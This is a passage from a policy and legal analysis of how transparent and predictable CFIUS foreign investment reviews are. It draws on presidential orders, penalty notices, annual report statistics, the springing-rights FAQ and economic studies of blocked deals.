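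Suirui relied on *Ralls*, arguing that the Committee had sent it only a summary of the evidence and not the unclassified record itself. The government replied that Section 721(e)(2) barred a district court from considering that defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the judge ruled in May that companies may raise constitutional defenses when the government sues them, but that the Committee's letters had told Suirui enough about the concerns and the evidence. The court then put Jupiter under an independent receiver.

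The ruling is preliminary, and a district court's decision does not bind other judges. Suirui appealed, and the dispute was unresolved in August 2026. If the decision stands, it settles roughly how much the Committee must tell the parties, but it gives the public no new right to reasons. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) identifies one substantive point in the ruling, which is that the court accepted Suirui's control of Jupiter as a danger in itself, without evidence that Suirui had misused that control.

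### What a later party can take from a presidential order

A presidential order is the only published decision in a CFIUS case that names the parties and announces a prohibition. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up a chip business it had bought from the New Jersey company Emcore in 2024. *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gives only two findings as its reasoning. The President found "credible evidence" that HieFo, through the purchase, "might take action that threatens to impair the national security of the United States", and he judged that other laws did not give him "adequate and appropriate authority" to deal with the matter.

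Both findings repeat the requirements that Section 721 sets for any prohibition. The order does not explain what HieFo might do, how the chips matter to national security, or why conditions would not have been enough. A later buyer of a chip company learns only that the President applied the statutory test and that HieFo failed it.

The same formula appears in President Obama's order against Ralls and in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025). Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Unwinding of 2020 Acquisition of U.S. Audio Visual Technology* (2025) notes that the President stated "only" that there was credible evidence. Without the names and dates, we could not tell from the findings which order concerned wind farms, video walls or chips.

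The instructions that follow the findings are more revealing. HieFo must keep outsiders away from the business's technical information, and the Committee may consider whether a new buyer is a US citizen or has ties to HieFo. The order also exempts the American members of HieFo's board from the ban on ownership. A reader might infer from these terms that the President was worried about the Chinese owner and the technology and had no objection to the American directors, but that would still be a guess about his reasons.

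Lawyers draw what guidance they can from such material. Paul, Weiss' *Order Requires Chinese Acquirer to Divest From US Technology Company* warns clients that even small asset purchases can attract the Committee's attention if they open a path to sensitive capabilities. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell buyers which deals survive review. Treasury also issued a statement on the HieFo decision. Such statements can identify the type of risk, but Section 721 doesn't require Treasury to publish them.

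The President's order in the Jupiter case left out many details that later became public in court. Seven months after he signed it, the Department of Justice filed its complaint, *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026). According to the complaint, the Committee feared someone might tamper with Jupiter's products inside military and critical infrastructure systems to access data or disable the systems. The complaint also describes how the Committee first requested a notice in March 2024, Suirui gave late answers and rejected the proposed conditions, and the Committee concluded that only abandoning the deal would be enough. It emerged in later proceedings that China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned telecom company, could appoint one of Suirui's directors.

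A lawyer could apply what the Justice Department's complaint against Suirui reveals. A Chinese buyer of a company that supplies military control rooms now knows that the Committee looks at board rights several steps up the chain of ownership and gives heavy weight to the target's place inside government systems. The complaint is one side's account, and Suirui disputes parts of it. The public has it only because Suirui missed the deadline to sell Jupiter; otherwise, the Justice Department would have had no reason to write it. The complaint also undercuts any claim that the government cannot safely describe this kind of risk, since it did so in open court.

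### Guidance, invented examples and penalties

The government has published several other texts that companies use in place of decisions. The table shows which parts of the definition these texts and the presidential orders meet.

| Text | Facts of a real case | Reasons | Grounds to expect like treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential orders | Parties, assets and dates | The statutory test, restated | None stated |
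| Examples in the regulations | None | Yes, on jurisdiction | Strong, because they are part of the rules |
| 2008 guidance | Types of past deals, without names or outcomes | General | Weak |
| Executive Order 14083 (2022) | None | Factors to consider | The Committee must consider them, but can weigh them as it likes |
| Enforcement guidelines (2022) | None | Factors that raise or lower a penalty | Weak |
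| Penalty notices | Conduct and amount, rarely the name | Brief | Some, for similar breaches |

Of what CFIUS publishes, the examples in the regulations are most like case law. In one, a foreign company buys seven percent of an American company's voting shares on the open market, purely as a passive investment. Treasury concludes that, assuming no other relevant facts, the purchase is not a transaction that could give the buyer control. Dozens of such examples show the limits of the Committee's jurisdiction, and lawyers can reason from them with some confidence. But the companies are hypothetical, like Tarrow, and the examples concern whether the Committee may review a deal. Brandsma already knows that the Committee may review its deal, because it is buying all of Tarrow.

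The best general text on risk is the guidance Treasury published in December 2008, after Congress told it to describe the types of deals that had raised national security considerations. The Swedish state fund could learn from this guidance, which draws on real cases, that government ownership alone does not decide a case, and that it helps if a fund invests on commercial grounds and makes its decisions independently of its government. But it could not learn whether any such investor had been cleared, or on what conditions. Treasury also cautioned that a deal of a listed type does not necessarily pose a risk. The guidance is nearly two decades old, and Congress has greatly widened the Committee's powers since then.

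President Biden's Executive Order 14083 updated the list of concerns in 2022, directing the Committee to consider supply chains, American technological leadership, repeated foreign investments in one industry, cybersecurity and Americans' sensitive data. The order helps lawyers predict what officials will ask, but because it contains no cases, it is much less help in predicting which answers will satisfy them.

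The Committee's penalty announcements come closest to a public record of its decisions. Its October 2022 enforcement guidelines list factors it weighs when a company breaks the rules, such as the harm done, whether the company acted deliberately and how quickly it reported the problem. They don't tie these factors to penalty amounts. In August 2024 the Committee announced six previously undisclosed penalties, five for breaches of mitigation agreements and one for false statements. It named only T-Mobile, which paid $60 million. Brower and Weigel point out that the Committee seems to have negotiated nearly all its penalties for these breaches, so the amounts may partly reflect bargaining.

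Each notice is about a paragraph long, but unlike the presidential orders, the notices connect conduct with a consequence. In one, shareholders removed a company's independent directors and left its security post vacant, and the company paid $8.5 million. In another, T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had been slow to report some of the incidents. A company with a mitigation agreement can compare its own lapse with these and estimate roughly what it might have to pay. Judging by the T-Mobile notice, the company's agreement required it to report such incidents promptly. Tarrow's lawyers, negotiating over the Navy drawings, could at least expect the Defense Department to ask for a similar term.

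## What can be learned from the annual report

The valve maker's lawyers can also consult the annual report that the Committee publishes each summer. A presidential order or a penalty notice concerns a single case, but the annual report covers all the filings of the previous year. It gives the public only totals, without details of individual cases. Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026) calls its contents "largely statistical".

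### What Congress gets and what the public gets

Section 721(m) requires the Treasury Secretary to send the report to the responsible committees of both chambers before July 31. For each deal, the report is supposed to give the outcome, including any mitigation agreement or presidential action, and basic information about the parties and the American company's business. A member of Congress reading the full version should therefore be able to see who bought Tarrow and that the case ended in an agreement. Subsection (m) does not require the Committee to explain why it accepted those terms.

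The Committee may classify "all appropriate portions" of the report, but it must publish an unclassified version. In the text on govinfo, Congress separately listed what the public version must contain, and almost every item concerns volume or speed. The Committee must disclose how many notices and declarations it received, how many it rejected, how many the parties withdrew and refiled, and how long each stage took. If it takes more than ten business days on average to comment on draft notices, it must explain the delay and how it will address the problem.

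The public version of the 2025 annual report came out on August 7, 2026, up to nineteen months after the decisions it counts. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns clients that the report does not reflect more recent pressures on the Committee.

### Why filings outnumber deals

CFIUS reported 140 declarations and 207 notices for 2025, a total of 347 filings. The table shows what happened to the notices, some of which appear in more than one row.

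| Notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All notices | 207 |
| Went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn and refiled in 2025 | 37 |
| Withdrawn and refiled in 2026 | 14 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned over security | 7 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Prohibited by the President | 2 |

Companies refiled 37 notices within the year, and each refiling counts as a new notice, so the 207 notices concerned about 170 deals. Fourteen of these deals were still undecided when 2026 began. Of the remaining 156 or so, the parties abandoned ten and the President prohibited two. The Committee therefore cleared about 144, or slightly fewer if the 207 notices include the three it rejected.

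The odds a company would calculate depend on which total it uses. Clearances with a mitigation agreement made up only 7 percent of notices but nearly 10 percent of deals that reached a final outcome.

Some declarations also overlap with notices. The Committee answered 36 declarations by requesting a notice and another 11 with a "shrug", and many of those companies presumably filed a notice for the same deal. The annual report doesn't give the number of separate deals, but a reader can estimate it. According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*, the Committee cleared 67 percent of "distinct transactions" in the first stage, before any investigation. It cleared 92 declarations and apparently 90 notices at that stage, since 114 of the 207 notices went to an investigation and the parties withdrew three before that point. If those 182 clearances make up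 67 percent of all deals, there were about 270 deals. The same clearances are only 52 percent of the 347 filings.

Even specialists interpret these figures differently. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) finds that mitigation held steady at 12 percent of notices, while Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) finds that several mitigation indicators fell. Both can be right, because the 12 percent includes temporary measures and conditions on abandoned deals, as well as agreements that led to clearance.

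It is harder to establish why there were fewer agreements. Pillsbury points to the government shutdowns and the administration's wish to speed up investment. DLA Piper (2026) cautions that a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a less rigorous review, because an agreement can't fix every concern. The Committee may have worried less about the deals it saw, or it may have rejected conditions it would once have accepted. Kirkland & Ellis count more deals abandoned over security than the year before, which fits the second explanation, but we would need to know the reasons in individual cases to choose between them.

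### How often Chinese notices failed

Suppose a journalist wants to know how often notices from Chinese investors failed on security grounds in 2025. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country. Across all countries, nine notices failed on security grounds. The parties abandoned seven of them, and the other two ended in a presidential prohibition.

The annual report breaks notices down by country, and by country and sector together, but no table breaks outcomes down by country. Anywhere from none to all of the nine failed notices could have been Chinese, so the journalist can write only that between 0 and 27 percent of Chinese notices failed.

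Presidential orders narrow the range because they name the buyer. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) identifies the Jupiter Systems case as one of the two prohibitions, and Jupiter's buyer, Suirui, is Chinese. The annual report doesn't name the other case, but the timing fits HieFo. The President had 15 days to decide and issued the HieFo order in January 2026, so the Committee almost certainly took up the notice in 2025. CFIUS probably counted HieFo under China because its owner is Chinese.

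| Information used | Chinese notices that failed | Share of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report alone | 0 to 9 | 0 to 27 percent |
| With the Jupiter order | 1 to 9 | 3 to 27 percent |
| With the HieFo order as well | 2 to 9 | 6 to 27 percent |

The orders raise only the lower bound. To lower the upper bound, the journalist would have to show that some of the seven abandoned deals had buyers from elsewhere, and would depend on the companies in those deals to disclose it.

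These percentages also count repeat notices for the same deal, and Chinese investors seem to have refiled unusually often. CFIUS notes that investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada rank highest when it counts each deal only once. Canadian investors filed 15 notices, so they had at most 15 deals under review by notice. China ranks no higher than Canada, so the same limit applies to Chinese investors, and at least 18 of their 33 notices would be repeat filings. The limit of 15 is approximate because CFIUS's wording doesn't make it entirely clear how it treated deals that began as declarations.

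With 15 or fewer Chinese deals, two prohibitions would mean that at least 13 percent of them failed, and nine failures would mean that at least 60 percent did. The same public figures are therefore consistent with both a headline that 6 percent of Chinese notices failed and a headline that most Chinese deals failed.

The numbers have other problems. CFIUS lists a notice under several countries if the investors come from several. Some of the Chinese deals may have been among those still pending in 2026. Some of the seven abandoned deals could have gone ahead if the parties had accepted the Committee's conditions, and a company that gave up for "commercial reasons" may have done so because the review took too long. Investors who expected to fail and never filed don't appear in the numbers, so even an exact failure rate wouldn't measure how strictly the Committee treats Chinese buyers.

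Treasury could easily produce the missing table of outcomes by country, but it is reluctant to publish similar data. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined mitigation agreements, Treasury classed even the number of active agreements by country as sensitive. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) therefore omits that breakdown. One objection to a table of outcomes is that, for a country with only one or two notices, it would reveal how a particular company fared. That objection is weak for a country with 33 notices, and Treasury could limit the table to countries with more than some minimum number.

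### Deals that readers can recognize

Sometimes the opposite happens, and the anonymous figures fail to hide a deal. The annual report for 2025 mentions a transaction that the parties filed in 2024 and that a President prohibited in 2025. The Committee then reviewed it again and adopted a mitigation agreement. CFIUS doesn't name the companies, but the description fits only Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. A reader can confirm this by elimination, because CFIUS records two presidential decisions on notices from 2024, and the other concerned property near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

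Leaving out the names protected nobody in that case, because the prohibition and its reversal were both public. The entry still does not explain why an agreement could resolve a danger that had seemed to require a prohibition.

A reader can also piece together less famous deals by comparing tables. A Jordanian investor filed one notice in 2025 and no declarations. Jordan has one entry in the table of critical technology purchases and one in the column for finance, information and services, so the American company must have been a critical technology business in that broad sector.

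The report also contains a legally required study of investment from countries that boycott Israel. The study lists ten Saudi purchases worth $58.53 billion in total, but only three of them had public prices. Manufacturing accounts for $30 million of the total, so the other $58.5 billion comes from at most two deals in finance, information and services. Takeovers of that size make the news. According to the study, the Committee either cleared each deal or examined it under its procedures for non-notified transactions. CFIUS thus comes close to confirming that it looked at these takeovers, despite its policy of not confirming reviews.

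### What the Committee remembers

The Committee is best placed to learn from past cases. It has the filings, the threat analyses and the records of what each company accepted or refused. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions, so it can see whether terms work in practice. If Tarrow's security officer quit and nobody replaced him for six months, the Defense Department might ask the valve maker for a deadline to fill the post. Treasury officials told GAO that they had worked with other agencies on standard wording for recurring terms, such as the duty to hire a security officer. Lessons from old cases can therefore reach a new company as a standard clause, without anyone telling the company where the clause came from.

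In 2025 Treasury also created an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists. Such an office could study hundreds of old cases together. But CFIUS describes its job as investigating and reviewing foreign investments, and doesn't mention studying how earlier decisions turned out.

Officials can have the files and still struggle to learn from them. GAO examined five of the agencies and found that they tracked agreements differently. The Energy Department wrote a detailed plan for each one. Homeland Security officials considered the agreements and their existing guidance sufficient, and Justice Department officials understood that Treasury kept the plans. Treasury officials said they had trouble counting violations, partly because agencies recorded them differently and partly because one reported violation might turn out to be several, or none. Without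 a reliable count, the Committee would struggle to tell which terms companies tend to break. Treasury was building a shared database at the time, and CFIUS now reports that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has a compliance plan.

GAO made five recommendations, and Treasury agreed with all of them. According to GAO's follow-up notes, Treasury had carried out three by mid-2025. Under one of these, the agencies committed to consider every two years whether each agreement is still needed. The other two remained open. Treasury had only drafted a common procedure for enforcement decisions and had not finished analyzing whether it had enough monitoring staff.

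Officials also learn by visiting companies, and the agencies made only 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 the year before. Visits fell even though, according to a Treasury official speaking in November 2024, the department had nearly doubled its monitoring team over several years (MLex, 2026). Wiley sees the drop as a sign of a "less strident enforcement posture." The shutdowns could also explain it, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

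### What Congress, auditors and outsiders can learn

Members of Congress can use their briefings on finished cases to ask whether the companies are meeting their conditions. The intelligence committees also receive the Director of National Intelligence's full threat analysis after a case ends, if the Director had to prepare one. A staff member with the right clearance could compare what the intelligence agencies feared in 2020 with what the buyer has done since. But Section 721 doesn't require anyone in Congress to make that comparison, and the staff member could not publish it.

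Auditors can examine many cases at once. GAO reviewed 19 mitigation agreements and found that 17 required the company to hire people who met specific criteria, 16 gave officials a right to enter and inspect, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. It cautioned that the sample might not represent other agreements. Treasury officials also told GAO that most violations were minor and usually happened while a company was first putting an agreement into effect. Tarrow's managers could use that information, which is available to them only because GAO asked for it.

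The 2024 audit examined how well the agencies monitor agreements, not whether the Committee should have cleared the deals. In a footnote, GAO lists a restricted 2019 audit that bears more directly on consistency. Judging by its title, GAO compared selected real estate deals and found that deals with some of the same risks could have different outcomes because of facts specific to each case. The valve maker's lawyers want something close to that comparison, but they can read only the title.

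More auditing may follow. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine how effectively agencies monitor compliance and whether they have the staff for it. She also questioned whether considerations other than national security had influenced these safeguards. Her request suggests that access to confidential briefings doesn't replace systematic study of cases.

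Companies learn mainly from their own cases, while scholars can follow trends in the report's totals. Parties withdrew 12 percent of notices during an investigation in 2016, 30 percent in 2022 and 28 percent in 2025, so a much larger share of reviews now continues past the first round than a decade ago. CFIUS warns, however, that it may be difficult to extrapolate from year to year because so much depends on the facts of each case. To test that warning, a scholar would need a list of deals with their features and outcomes. The public can assemble one only from cases that companies or Presidents announced, and those are unlikely to be typical.

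### Whether a decision was right

A complete list of the Committee's decisions would not show whether they were good decisions, which is hard to judge even for officials with access to every file.

The Committee cleared roughly 130 of the notices filed in 2025 without conditions. If a buyer in such a deal later steals designs for a foreign military, the mistake will become known only if someone detects the theft and connects it with the purchase. Section 721 requires a monitoring plan for each mitigation agreement, but it sets no similar duty for deals cleared without an agreement.

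Officials can check whether a company complies with an agreement, but compliance is weak evidence that the terms were right. Brandsma might follow every rule and the drawings might still leak through a route nobody had thought of. If nothing leaked, the rules might have worked, or Brandsma might never have been a danger.

Officials learn even less from a prohibition, because the buyer never gets the chance to show that the deal would have been harmless. The record therefore contains almost no evidence of excessive caution, while a harmful clearance may eventually become a scandal. Officials who learned only from visible failures would tend to become stricter over time, even if the threat had not grown. Pressure to welcome investment works against this tendency, but it doesn't help them identify which past prohibitions were unnecessary.

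In section 721(m), Congress asks for something close to an account of results, a detailed discussion of "all perceived adverse effects of covered transactions" that the Committee will take into account in the coming year. In the public report for 2025, CFIUS gives its general list of what raises concern and refers to the 2008 guidance. It doesn't describe any harm that a past deal caused. The classified version may contain more.

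Published reasons would let outsiders examine a decision without waiting for its results, though they would not reveal what a blocked buyer would have done. In the U.S. Steel case, the prohibition and its reversal could both be sound if the agreement contained protections that nobody had offered before. If the companies had offered much the same terms the first time, at least one of the decisions needs a better explanation. Readers could tell which was true if they could compare the Committee's reasons in the two reviews.

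## Predicting an outcome without published decisions

Before the Swedish firm signs a contract to buy the valve maker, its directors will want to know whether they have to file with CFIUS, how long a review would take, and what conditions the Committee would demand. CFIUS is predictable for them to the extent that their lawyers can estimate the answers in advance. A lawyer may be confident about one answer and have little idea about another.

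The duty to file is the easiest to predict. The lawyers can check the valves and the buyer's owners against the rules on mandatory filings, which define most of the terms they need. It is harder to predict whether the Committee will step into a deal that looks foreign on both sides. In 2021 a Chinese private equity firm tried to buy Magnachip, a chipmaker based in South Korea with no employees, tangible assets or sales operations in the United States. The parties didn't file, but CFIUS asked them to and then refused to clear the deal. The Committee never published its reasoning, but Eichensehr and Hwang (2023) write in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* that it apparently relied on Magnachip's incorporation in Delaware, its New York stock listing and a Delaware subsidiary.

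The lawyers can give only a rough estimate of timing. The statutory deadlines suggest about three months, but the draft stage and any refiling add to that. Parties refiled roughly a quarter of the distinct deals in 2024. According to *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, some practitioners tell companies to allow five to six months. The Swedish firm can plan for six months, but it can't know beforehand whether the process will take that long.

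Conditions are the hardest to predict. About one in ten of the deals that reached an outcome in 2025 ended in a mitigation agreement, but that rate covers many companies that sell nothing to the Navy. The lawyers know from GAO's audit that agreements often require a security officer and a right of inspection. They don't know whether the Defense Department would also bar Swedish engineers from the valve designs. That ban might remove the buyer's whole reason for buying the company, whereas a security officer would add a salary to its expenses.

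### What practitioners know

Lawyers fill part of this gap with what they learned from cases they handled and cannot disclose. A lawyer who has taken six Navy suppliers through review knows which questions the Defense Department tends to ask and how it reacted when a client offered separate computer networks. Law firms also hire former officials, who may have seen far more cases and saw them from the side that made the decisions. They aren't allowed to reveal what any company filed, but they can warn a client that its plan for protecting the designs probably won't satisfy the staff.

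Talking to CFIUS staff also helps. They won't give advisory opinions, but they comment on draft notices, and an experienced lawyer can learn a lot from their questions. If they ask where the Swedish engineers will work, someone is probably worried about access to the designs.

Securities filings add some public facts. Magnachip told its investors that it would not get CFIUS clearance. Another chipmaker, Marvell, disclosed in 2019 that it had agreed with the Committee to take cybersecurity, physical security and training measures. Law firms collect such disclosures in free client alerts and add practical advice. Covington (2023), for example, advised investment funds to talk to their own investors before filing, because the funds would have only three days to answer the Committee's questions, or two for a declaration.

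Outsiders can recover only part of the record from public sources. In *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment*, Capkun and Grazioli (2024) searched news databases and securities filings for deals that a President had blocked or that the parties had withdrawn because they couldn't get clearance, then checked the results against company websites. CFIUS's annual reports count 68 such deals from 2015 to 2019, and the search turned up 37. They left out deals that the Committee cleared with conditions, because the terms aren't public.

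Specialists seem to know things that others don't. Eichensehr and Hwang observe that when President Biden's 2022 order listed supply chains, cybersecurity and other concerns, expert CFIUS lawyers already understood that the Committee considered them. But each firm sees only its own clients' cases, so two firms may draw opposite conclusions. A lawyer who knows which terms the Committee accepted may not know why. Clients can't check the lawyer's advice, because the lawyer can't show them the cases behind it.

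### Who has to do without this knowledge

Eichensehr and Hwang write that information about past CFIUS actions is available "for the right price", and they worry about a few advisers controlling knowledge that matters to the public. Funds that file several times a year need those advisers least, because they have records of their own cases. The Swedish firm, on its first American purchase, has no such records. The valve maker's owners may be in a worse position, because they will sell their company only once. If the buyer were a large fund, it might know much better than they did how likely the deal was to fail.

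Newcomers can hire the same lawyers, but good advice costs proportionally more on a small deal. A $200,000 fee, for example, would add 0.04 percent to the cost of a $500 million takeover and 4 percent to that of a $5 million investment in a start-up. A small investor without that advice might file unnecessarily, accept conditions that an experienced buyer would have resisted, or invest in another country. CFIUS publishes no comparison of first-time and repeat filers, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

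If decisions were published, experienced lawyers would still read them better than beginners. But the valve maker's owners could at least look up Tarrow's case themselves and ask their lawyer why theirs should turn out differently.

### How contracts divide the risk

A buyer and a seller who can't predict the Committee's decision can still agree on who bears the loss if the decision goes against them. They usually begin with a closing condition, so neither side has to complete the sale unless CFIUS clears it. They may also settle how much the buyer must concede to win clearance. The Swedish firm might promise to accept a security officer but keep the right to withdraw if the Committee bars its engineers from the designs. The seller may ask for a reverse termination fee, which the buyer pays if the deal fails for lack of clearance.

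Suppose the Swedish firm offers $100 million for the valve maker, and an American rival offers $94 million with no CFIUS risk. If the Swedish deal collapses after six months of uncertainty, the company will sell for only $85 million because some staff and customers will have left. The table shows the probability of clearance at which the two offers are worth the same to the owners on average.

| Reverse termination fee | Chance of clearance at which the offers are equal |
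|---|---|
| None | 60 percent |
| $3 million | 50 percent |
| $5 million | 40 percent |
| $9 million | 0 percent |

With a fee of $9 million, the owners get at least $94 million whether or not CFIUS clears the deal, so they don't need to estimate its chances. The buyer now carries the risk, and how much it expects that risk to cost depends on what it knows. If its lawyers are confident that the chance of clearance is 95 percent, the promise costs it $450,000 on average. If they can't rule out a chance as low as 60 percent, a cautious board has to allow for an average cost of $3.6 million. An experienced bidder can therefore budget less for the fee than a newcomer whose deal is equally safe.

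Eichensehr and Hwang think that CFIUS upsets the basic assumption that parties who spend more on planning before they sign a contract will lose less in disputes afterwards. The assumption holds fairly well for antitrust, because the agencies publish orders and argue cases in open court. Merging companies can therefore guess which businesses they may have to sell and agree in advance on who will sell them. Eichensehr and Hwang argue that such planning may be wasted with CFIUS, because its process is secret and changing, and it can review a deal years after closing.

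That goes too far for companies that file, because safe harbor ends most of the risk once the Committee clears the deal. The argument is stronger for conditions. The Swedish firm and the valve maker can easily write a clause about a security officer, but they can't assign the cost of a demand that neither has thought of.

Eichensehr and Hwang also suspect that government secrecy encourages secrecy among companies. Parties who don't know what will attract the Committee's attention may move sensitive details from the main contract into private side letters, where investors and regulators are less likely to see them. Eichensehr and Hwang present this as a possibility for further research. If parties do this, it probably matters most for deals they don't file, because a notice requires them to tell the Committee a great deal anyway.

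### The May 2023 answer on investments made in stages

Even the rules on when to file have surprised specialists. Companies must make a mandatory filing at least 30 days before a deal's "completion date". Many foreign investors used to split their deals into stages. They paid and received shares at once, but waited for the Committee's clearance before taking the rights that made filing mandatory, such as a board seat. Lawyers called these "springing rights". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the consensus among lawyers, based on the rule and its official preamble, was that the completion date was the day these rights took effect. Morgan Lewis' *How the CFIUS Springing Rights FAQ Could Impact Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2023) explains that sovereign wealth funds also liked the arrangement because it let them assess the regulatory situation before they committed to fuller disclosure.

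On May 11, 2023, CFIUS added an answer to the frequently asked questions on its website, stating that the completion date is the earliest date on which the investor acquires any of the equity. Sidley's *Springing Rights Are Not Permissible When a CFIUS Filing Is Mandatory* reproduces the Committee's example, in which an investor acquires 25 percent of a company on July 1 but gets control only after the review. If the filing is mandatory, the last day to file is June 1.

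The change is awkward for a start-up that is short of money. For example, a start-up that makes export-controlled sensors might agree on terms with a foreign investor on June 15 and be due to run out of cash on July 10. Under the old practice, it could have taken the money in June and given the investor a board seat in the fall. Under the new answer, it can't issue the shares before July 15 even if it files on the day it agrees on terms, so it must borrow to cover the gap or find an American investor.

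CFIUS presented its position as a clarification, but White & Case's *New CFIUS Guidance Negates Use of “Springing Rights” for Mandatory Filings* calls it a significant change in practice. The firm reports that the Committee had generally permitted springing rights for nearly five years and, to its knowledge, had never penalized anyone for using them. Few people outside the specialist firms could have known about this practice, and it proved a poor predictor of what the Committee did next.

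The Committee has a reasonable argument from the text. Baker McKenzie's *CFIUS Issues FAQ Related to Springing Rights and Mandatory Filings* (2023) quotes a definition of the completion date as the earliest date on which any ownership interest changes hands or a relevant change in rights occurs. A beginner who read that definition literally might have filed on time when an expert relying on years of practice filed late.

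CFIUS restated the definition and gave its example, but it did not explain why it had allowed so many deals to proceed on the opposite reading. Investors who had already closed in stages were left unsure whether the Committee now thought they had broken the rule. Covington warned that the answer created uncertainty about when to file in multi-stage deals. Winston & Strawn's *CFIUS Publishes New FAQs Regarding Mandatory Filings and Disclosure Requirements* (2023) points out that CFIUS has few FAQs and seldom updates them, so lawyers study even a short answer like this one closely.

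If the Committee had published a decision in 2019 that accepted springing rights, lawyers would have had more to rely on than an absence of fines. The Committee could still have changed its mind, but it would have had a specific decision to overrule and an obvious occasion to explain why. If it had always thought the practice was wrong, a published decision could have corrected the lawyers four years earlier.

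### Measuring what uncertainty costs

Critics of national security reviews say that unpredictability drives investors away whatever the Committee decides. Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control* argues that capital is mobile and that uncertainty about which deals a review will cover itself deters investors. This is plausible, but the best data are on what happens to an industry after a deal in it fails, which is a slightly different question.

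Capkun and Grazioli studied 23 failed bids for listed American companies between 2008 and 2019. Three ended in a presidential decision, and the parties withdrew the other 20 when they couldn't get clearance. After adjusting for market movements, the targets' shares fell about 6 percent in the few days around the news. Shares in the targets' industries fell 3 percent over one month and 9 percent over six.

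Capkun and Grazioli then compared companies in those industries with those in other industries, before and after each failure. In the following three years, the affected companies cut capital spending by about 20 percent. The drop was 7.6 percentage points, compared with average annual spending across the sample of 37 percent of the value of property and equipment. The cuts were concentrated among companies that already had trouble raising money. Foreign takeovers in these industries became rarer, and domestic buyers didn't make up the difference.

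*Shielding or Stifling* (Huang, 2025) used a similar before-and-after comparison to examine patents, with cases from 2008 through 2017. After news that CFIUS had blocked an acquisition, entrepreneurial firms in the affected sectors produced 18.26 percent fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted about three years.

These effects are large, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from secrecy. Investors also learn from a blocked deal that the Committee is stricter about an industry than they had thought. Even if the Committee had published detailed reasons for each of the 23 failures, companies like the targets would still have lost some foreign buyers. Huang's method relies on confidentiality to make the news of a block a surprise. But the Committee's reviews were confidential throughout both samples, so neither study can compare secret decisions with open ones.

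In Capkun and Grazioli's sample, 21 of the 23 buyers were Chinese, and 19 of the deals failed during or after the 2016 presidential campaign. Some of the decline in investment may therefore reflect a general turn against Chinese money, although Capkun and Grazioli argue that other measures at the time, such as tariffs, mostly hit different industries.

*Selective Scrutiny*, an event study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, suggests that strictness matters a good deal. After Congress expanded the Committee's powers in 2018, Chinese firms sharply reduced their American technology acquisitions, while firms from close US allies were relatively unaffected. The confidentiality rule applies equally to both groups, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference, though it may have contributed. A British buyer can reasonably expect clearance without reading any precedents, but a Chinese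 buyer with a harmless target has no published clearances to compare its deal with, so it can't easily tell whether the deal differs from the ones that failed.

Secrecy also weakens research on whether the Committee treats buyers fairly. *Are Chinese Acquirers Discriminated against in Cross-border Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Chen, Li and Wang) uses CFIUS cases gathered from news reports and company announcements, and concludes that Chinese acquirers faced unfair treatment. But cases that reach the news are probably more contentious than the rest, and outside researchers can't see the threat analyses. Apparent prejudice in the data could reflect decisions based on good intelligence, or the intelligence itself could be biased.

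To isolate the effect of secrecy, a researcher could compare industries where a failed buyer had disclosed the Committee's reasons with industries where nobody had. If knowing the reasons helps investors predict decisions, they should mark down only the companies that resemble the target rather than the whole industry. There may be too few such disclosures for a reliable answer. Less foreign investment would also not always be a loss. Eichensehr and Hwang leave the overall effect on deal volume open, but they point out that avoiding deals that raise genuine security concerns may be efficient for the parties.

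### Do most buyers need precedents?

Defenders of the present system can reply that most companies get a quick and favorable answer. Most deals clear in the first stage, and CSIS puts the clearance rate over the past five years at 90 percent. A Canadian pension fund that wants to buy a chain of garden centers can sign with some confidence, and it would learn little of use from decisions about Navy docks. Defenders can add that detailed published rules would help hostile buyers design deals to evade them.

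The clearance rate reassures buyers like the pension fund, but it helps the Swedish firm much less because it groups the valve maker with the garden centers. It also leaves out deals that cautious boards never signed. These are the cases where precedents would help most and where hostile buyers would study them most closely.

The worry about evasion hardly applies to the rules on when to file, because a hostile state would gain almost nothing from knowing which date starts the 30-day count. When mandatory filing began, CFIUS could have published its reading of the completion date, with its reasons, and spared many honest companies a surprise.

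### The Known Investor program

Treasury is trying to speed up reviews for investors it already knows. In February 2025 President Trump called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, based on "objective standards" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2026). Treasury responded with the Known Investor program, in which investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. CFIUS has tested the idea since May 2025 with some of its most frequent filers, whose names are confidential. The full program should start in 2027, according to Fitzgerald (2026).

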